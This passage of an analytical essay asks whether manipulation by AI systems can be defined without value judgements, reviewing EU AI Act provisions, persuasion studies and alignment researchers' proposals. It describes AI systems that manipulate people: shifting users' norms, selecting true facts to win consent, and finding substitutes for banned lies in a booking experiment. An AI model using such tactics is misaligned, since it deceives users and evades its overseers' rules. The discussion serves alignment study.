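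A neighbouring provision, Article 5(1)(b), prohibits systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. The June 2023 version refers to characteristics such as age, mental ability, economic situation and personality traits, and doesn't mention informed decisions. Franklin and colleagues would replace "personality traits" with "psychological traits", meaning relatively stable characteristics that someone has measured or inferred from data, and would include suggestibility. With a list like this, a court doesn't have to work out what makes something a weakness. But "relatively stable" would probably leave out tiredness and grief, which an AI system could also learn to exploit.

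They also object that the ban protects people's behaviour but not their preferences. A system might change what someone wants today and affect what she does only years later, when it would be hard to connect the two. Extending the ban to preferences would cover such cases, but it would raise the question of which changes in preference are welcome.

Current tests would give a court only part of the evidence it needs. In DeepMind's finance studies, 62% of participants who talked to the AI that had only a goal changed sides, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. If the cards are the right baseline, and the AI didn't deter anyone who would have switched after reading them, then 27 in every 100 participants who talked to it took a position they would not otherwise have taken. The results can't identify these participants, and don't show whether the AI impaired their ability to decide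 or explained the funds better.

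## Is a value-light definition impossible in principle?

An AI system that clearly explains two investment funds may select its facts, adapt to the listener and change her mind, but so may one that talks her into the wrong fund. Perhaps nobody has yet found a good enough test to tell the two systems apart. Some AI alignment researchers suspect that any such test would have to include a judgement about which changes of mind are good.

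### Explaining and manipulating

One argument for this view starts from what a good explainer does.

1. Nearly every AI system has some reason to influence us. It may need us to do something, or its goals may include our states of mind. Even a benevolent system would want us to be happy.
2. Suppose a benevolent system knows far more than we do and wants to tell us something important. It has to simplify, leave out details (some of them arguably relevant), stress what helps us follow and play down what would confuse us.
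3. A clever manipulator does all of this too.
4. Truthfulness doesn't separate them. A manipulator can mislead people with true statements, and even if he tells the whole truth, he can choose the order.
5. The only remaining difference seems to be whether the listener understands the situation better at the end.
6. Understanding is hard to measure, and a system that we reward for producing it will aim at a particular state of our minds, which is what worried us about manipulators.

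Step 5 overlooks disclosure, which is another difference between explanation and manipulation. An explainer can usually say "I left out the tax rules because they don't affect you" and still be convincing, but a salesman who left out the fees can't admit it and still be convincing. Testing for disclosure misclassified some earlier cases, but it separates many explanations from many manipulations. Step 6 is more of a problem for training than for definition. A maths tutor aims at a state of the pupil's mind, and nobody objects. The danger is that a system trained on an imperfect measure of understanding will learn to exploit the imperfections.

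Teachers routinely measure understanding, for instance by asking pupils to predict what will happen in a new case. This works well for algebra, but some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination, and good exam results would not change their minds. Accurate predictions also don't guarantee better choices, as the slot machine example showed.

It might be easier to define good explanation than to define manipulation, just as computer security experts often prefer a list of permitted programs to a list of forbidden ones. A system could tell people whatever is most valuable for them to know. Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as

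E[max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*, information)] − max over *a* of E(*U* | *a*),

where *a* is the listener's choice and *U* her utility. By this measure, the clever prosecutor's investigation is worth nothing to the judge, while a fully revealing one would have been worth a good deal. So this rule criticises the prosecutor, which the gap formula could not do.

But the formula assumes that the listener makes the best possible use of what she learns, so it contains a normative model of choice. It also handles some cases badly. A true remark that only makes someone sad has no value for her decisions, but few people would call it manipulation.

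The argument from explanation rules out the obvious definitions, but it doesn't prove that every definition fails. A correct one might exist but be too complicated for people to understand, or the word "manipulation" might cover several conflicting ideas.

### Pairs that match

The argument has a more general form. Let *F*(*m*) be all the facts that a definition uses about an influence *m*. If

*F*(*m*) = *F*(*n*),

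but *m* is legitimate and *n* is not, the definition must misclassify one of them. Several definitions have already failed in this way, although in each case a further fact separates the pair.

| Pair | What matches | What could separate them |
|---|---|---|
| Maths lesson and outrage post | Causal diagram and click rates | Whether the user would endorse the change |
| Bakery and house seller | The smell of cookies and its effect on mood | What is for sale |
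| Janice's holiday and Janice's theft | Repeated appeals to guilt | Whether she took the money |
| Bob's conspiracy theories and Diana's exercise | Scores before and after the change | Whether the change depends on false beliefs |

If one influence is manipulative and another isn't, they probably always differ in some other fact too. It would be odd to call only one of them manipulative if they had the same words, speaker, listener, history and consequences. The argument can therefore defeat any definition that uses too few facts, but it can't show that every definition fails. In theory, a definition could be an enormous table that gives a verdict for every possible influence. People could apply the table without thinking about good reasoning, but its author could hardly have written it without doing so.

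A smaller example shows where the standard comes in. Suppose the same advertisement for a screening test frightens two people equally. One has a 10% chance of having the disease and the other has a chance of one in 10,000, and we think the advertisement manipulates only the second. The difference in risk separates them. To judge everyone in between, we need a rule such as "the advertisement is manipulative if

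fear > *f*(risk)".

Both quantities are measurable, and a computer could apply the rule. But *f* specifies how frightened people ought to be at each level of risk, so it is a normative model of fear.

Extra facts can separate each pair of cases, but we may still need a standard to decide what those facts imply for the next case. This problem is much smaller when the verdict depends on whether a claim is false or something is concealed. For example, a false survival rate is false whatever the patient's risk. The problem is worst when people agree on every fact but disagree about the verdict, as they do about nudges, because no further fact will settle the disagreement.

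### Is there a precise concept to find?

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), Steven Byrnes suggests a reason the search might fail. Byrnes works on the safety of future AI systems that would resemble human brains, and he has considered giving such a system a desire for people to feel good, restrained by something like human pride in respecting other people's wishes. He fears that the desire would override the restraint, because the system could gradually change people's norms until they welcomed a life of drugged bliss.

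A precise definition of manipulation might prevent this. Byrnes is looking for what the alignment researcher John Wentworth calls a "True Name", a definition that still holds when a powerful system searches for ways around it.

He thinks our ordinary judgements of manipulation rest on an intuitive picture of free will. Other people's behaviour surprises us, and we treat the surprise as a property of the person instead of a gap in our knowledge. We can still often predict the result of the behaviour, as when someone reaches for a cup of coffee, and we say that she wants that result. In this picture, a want begins with the person and has no earlier cause. Suppose Bob lies to someone about what a button does, and she presses it. We trace the event back through her action to Bob's will and stop there, so we say that he manipulated her.

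People's wants have earlier causes, including biology, circumstances and hunger. The better an AI system can predict a person, the less sense it makes to treat her will as the start of a causal chain. Byrnes adds that whether we call an influence "counsel" or "manipulation" tends to depend on whether we like it. People who are good at changing what others want usually think of themselves as inspiring. He expects that an AI system could likewise shift people's norms while believing that it was only giving advice.

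His conclusion is tentative. His current guess is that manipulation has no True Name, or none that would help with alignment.

Byrnes accepts that a concept with confused origins can be replaced by a sound one. Intuitive physics is wrong in places, yet many of its concepts correspond roughly to exact ones. One commenter on his post describes deception without mentioning free will. In that description, a speaker says false or partial things that predictably give another person false beliefs, and that person acts on them in a way that serves the speaker's preferences. Byrnes replied that he discussed free will to make readers take seriously the possibility that no definition exists, and that his review of proposed definitions was more important.

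His doubts seem more serious for wants than for beliefs. We can check a belief against the facts whatever caused it, but to judge a want we need some idea of which causes are acceptable. Another commenter proposes that people act freely when their own psychology mainly explains what they do. That removes the need for an uncaused cause, but it would also seem to count a successfully brainwashed person as free, since she too acts on her own wants.

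### An AI that doesn't mind what people conclude

In one proposal from Byrnes's review, an AI system would give people relevant information without trying to influence what they end up wanting. Their wants might change, but the system would not have chosen the information to change them in a particular direction. This condition concerns the system's aims, not how well people reason.

A commenter suggests a way to recognise a system that breaks it, which is to ask whether the outcome depends on who is listening. A system that wants a world full of pink ponies will adapt its arguments until everybody wants ponies, including people who hate horses. If θ describes the listener,

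P(wants ponies | θ) ≈ 1 for every θ.

People who receive honest counsel would reach different conclusions, because they care about different things.

Under this test, an adviser who mentions a hospital's infection rate is not manipulative, provided that patients with other priorities still choose the hospital. But a tutor whose pupils all conclude that 7 × 8 is 56 counts as manipulative, and the commenter admits that good advice may sometimes lead everyone to the same answer. The test also misses a sales system that finds the product each customer is least able to resist, because its customers would buy different things, even though they would do so only because they had different weaknesses.

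Byrnes thinks indifference would make an advanced AI system useless for its most important job, which is to discover surprising truths, especially about AI safety, and explain them to us. To explain a difficult idea, a system has to aim for the listener to understand it, detect when she is confused and try another approach. It is then optimising what she will believe, which can't be cleanly separated from what she wants.

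This is a good objection to a system that is indifferent to everything in the listener's mind, but it may not apply to a system with a narrower indifference. A commenter proposes that the system should try to help people fully understand the evidence and arguments, without trying to make them accept the conclusion. If they understood an argument and still dismissed it out of prejudice, the system would not try to change their minds. A teacher of religious studies does something similar when she helps atheists understand a doctrine.

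The system would still have to choose which arguments to explain. It could clearly explain nine arguments for one side and only one for the other. Its developers could require a balanced selection, but they would need to decide what counts as balance when most of the good arguments are on one side. It is also hard to see how someone could fully understand a mathematical proof and reject the theorem.

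Another commenter would allow AI systems to influence beliefs only in certain ways. A system helping to write rules for AI behaviour could explain the relevant considerations, but could not base its plans on what its readers would then do. If it thought the usual reading of a rule was dangerous, it would say so in an open note instead of framing the discussion to get the rule changed. These limits mostly concern planning and openness, so the proposal comes close to being value-light, but somebody still has to judge which considerations are relevant.

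Willingness to explain patiently doesn't show that an explanation is good. A sincere conspiracy theorist also wants his listener to understand, as noted in a further comment. He could have the same motive, method and persistence as a good explainer and differ only in being wrong. An auditor could use that difference to tell them apart only on questions where she already knew the answer.

*On The Formal Definition of Alignment*, a short forum post, proposes that the system supply accurate data and valid inferences while the user keeps control of her values. When they discuss values, each should be about equally likely to change position. An auditor could count these changes, but a system could pass by changing its position only on matters that didn't affect its goals. Judging whether inferences are valid also requires a standard of reasoning, but the standard applies to the system's arguments,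 not to the user's response to them.

### Replies about values and trust

Max Harms devised the formula that compares a person's values with and without the system. Byrnes objected that even plain facts can change what people want. Harms replied that he meant terminal values, the things people want for their own sake, not their plans for getting them. Under this distinction, a system is allowed to tell someone that a shop is closed, even though she will then stop wanting to go there, but not to change how much she cares about pigs by telling her intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes added a note to his post saying that his objection might be overstated.

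Harms's distinction works for much ordinary advice. A patient who hears about a hospital's infection rate changes her plan, but she wanted to stay healthy all along. The pig stories are harder to classify, because a listener who already cares about all animal suffering may learn something relevant to her diet, while another begins to care only because of the stories. To tell them apart, the system has to know what each listener valued beforehand, and Armstrong and Mindermann proved that values can't be inferred from behaviour alone.

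Byrnes also discusses Jacob Cannell, who proposed in 2022 that AI systems should aim to empower people, roughly by increasing their ability to achieve whatever goals they have. Byrnes suspected Cannell of hoping that a system would learn to avoid being manipulated and then apply the idea to humans. Cannell answered that empowering people does not rule out manipulating them, since manipulation might be the best way to maximise their long-term potential. He thinks every approach to alignment faces this trade-off, as parents do with their children. His reply makes empowerment an unlikely source for a definition of manipulation.

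Abram Demski would ask whether a change of opinion is "legitimate". He starts from a principle of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, which tells a person to trust her own future opinions:

P(*A* | tomorrow I will give *A* probability *r*) = *r*.

If a person learns that she will be 70% confident of something tomorrow, she should be 70% confident of it now. This principle has sensible exceptions, since she shouldn't trust the opinions she will have when drunk or after someone has gaslit her. Demski calls a process of changing one's mind legitimate if it respects this principle.

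A researcher could apply this by asking people which processes they trust, without judging whether that trust is deserved. But someone may trust a charming fraud and distrust a good teacher. Demski says he has offered a convenient term, and that what makes a process legitimate remains a big question. He expects the answer to be as complex as human values.

Wentworth gives a reason to think a True Name exists. A general intelligence probably solves large problems by dividing them into smaller ones. The part working on one small problem could often do better by taking over the other parts, but a mind in which this kept happening would not work. So any capable mind must have some way to stop its parts from manipulating one another, and perhaps there is one natural way to do it. Wentworth admits that the argument doesn't show what that way is.

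Byrnes doubts that human minds have such separate parts. He thinks people keep the larger goal in the background while they work on a detail, and Wentworth replies that they often lose track of it. Even if Wentworth is right about minds, the solution might not work between people. The parts of a mind serve a common goal, which gives a standard for judging when one part has interfered with another, but a clinic's chatbot and a patient may not share a goal.

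### A boundary around the person

A more thoroughly value-light proposal treats manipulation as trespass across a Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates a system from its surroundings. Once we know the state of the blanket, knowing about the outside doesn't help us predict the inside.

In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Andrew Critch adapts this idea to living things. At each time *t*, he divides the world into an organism's interior *V*ₜ, its environment *E*ₜ, and a boundary that consists of perceptions *P*ₜ and actions *A*ₜ. Influence is supposed to enter through perception and leave through action. Critch calls influence that enters in any other way "infiltration", and measures it by the conditional mutual information

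I(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ).

This is how much information the environment adds about the organism's next internal state and action when we already know the organism's present state and what it perceives. It is zero if the environment affects the organism only through perception.

*Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (Chris Lakin, 2023) defines a violation of someone's boundary as infiltration across their Markov blanket, without reference to good reasoning or even to what the person wants. *Agent membranes and causal distance* describes the goal as treating boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

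Such a definition would cover a device that altered someone's brain directly, but it needs a threshold for most physical influences. A commenter on another of Lakin's posts asks how much of a toxin one person may give another before it violates the recipient's boundary, since we all breathe out carbon dioxide and a little alcohol differs from a lot.

The definition covers almost no manipulation by conversation. A false survival rate reaches the patient through her ears. Once we know what she was like beforehand and what she heard, knowing the true rate doesn't further help us predict what she will think next, so infiltration is zero. It is also zero in the other four test cases and for a subliminal advertisement, which has to reach the eye before it can affect anyone. As a commenter on Lakin's article remarks, it doesn't help much to know that an attacker can hijack you only through the expected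 channel.

People can often resist words, and one could defend this result on that basis. But the most worrying AI system could predict a person well enough to calculate which words would produce the intended response, and those words would also reach her through her ears.

Critch also describes an organism by a decision rule, which predicts its next state and action from its present state and perceptions. The rule is descriptive, so it can be accurate even if the organism decides badly. Critch doesn't count a crossing as a violation if it follows the organism's own rule, as when two single-celled creatures both open up to exchange DNA. We might therefore call an influence manipulative if the person's old decision rule no longer describes her afterwards.

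Whether manipulation breaks a rule describing someone's behaviour depends on how detailed the rule is. A complete rule for a man's behaviour would already specify how he reacts to a cult's methods, so joining the cult wouldn't break it. A simpler rule, such as "she avoids sums", would break if someone manipulated her into liking sums, but it would also break if a good maths lesson had the same effect.

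Someone also has to decide where the boundary is, because a Markov blanket is defined relative to a model of the world, and a different choice of variables may give a different blanket. Demski argued in *Agent boundaries aren't Markov blankets* that Markov blankets can't represent the boundaries of agents, but he no longer endorses the argument. Critch needs only an approximate boundary in any case.

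Some supporters want boundaries for a different purpose. According to *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, the researcher davidad hopes to make human survival very likely without giving AI systems much ethics. He thinks rules about boundaries could prevent deaths from violence and pandemics, but not from cancer, which occurs inside the blanket. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* includes the objection that no finite set of rules would ensure survival, and that following one could lead to a dystopia. For example, an AI system could talk a society into giving up its freedom without piercing anyone's blanket.

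### Banning the worst practices

Someone who accepts the argument from explanation can still agree that extreme manipulation differs from explanation. Developers could forbid particular practices without classifying every case in between.

In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) says it will not allow people to use the models for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. This rule bans manipulation by name, so whoever enforces it has to decide what counts as manipulation. Narrower rules, such as the earlier ones against false statements and repeated requests, are easier to check. A list of such rules could also forbid threats to end a conversation and messages too brief to notice.

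People who disagree about how guilty Janice should feel could agree on most of that list. It probably comes closer than any other proposal to being value-light while still covering some clear cases of manipulation. Unlike the philosophical views that treat manipulation as a loose cluster of features, it isn't meant to cover every case.

A list is weak because a system may find a substitute for whatever is on it. Suppose a clinic rewards its chatbot for every patient who consents to an operation. A full account of the operation gets consent from 50% of patients, a clever selection of true facts from 66%, and a lie from 70%. Banning lies removes only four of the 20 percentage points that the chatbot could gain by misleading people. In Williams and colleagues' booking experiment, a model whose training no longer rewarded lies learned to discourage bookings instead.

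A less capable system may not find the substitute, and a system with values close to ours has less reason to look for it. If the clinic rewarded its chatbot only when an operation suited the patient, the chatbot would gain little by selecting facts cleverly. But the clinic would then have to decide which operations suit which patients, and it would be relying less on the list.

Users could add to the list themselves. A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests telling an AI system to report anything it does that the user might consider manipulative, so that she can object. He expects this to work well enough if the system's goal is to follow instructions. Another commenter replies that a system with a strong preference for pink ponies would look for methods that she wouldn't consider manipulative during the conversation, even if she would have objected to them beforehand. The system would be limited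 by the user's own standard, but it could change that standard by talking to her.
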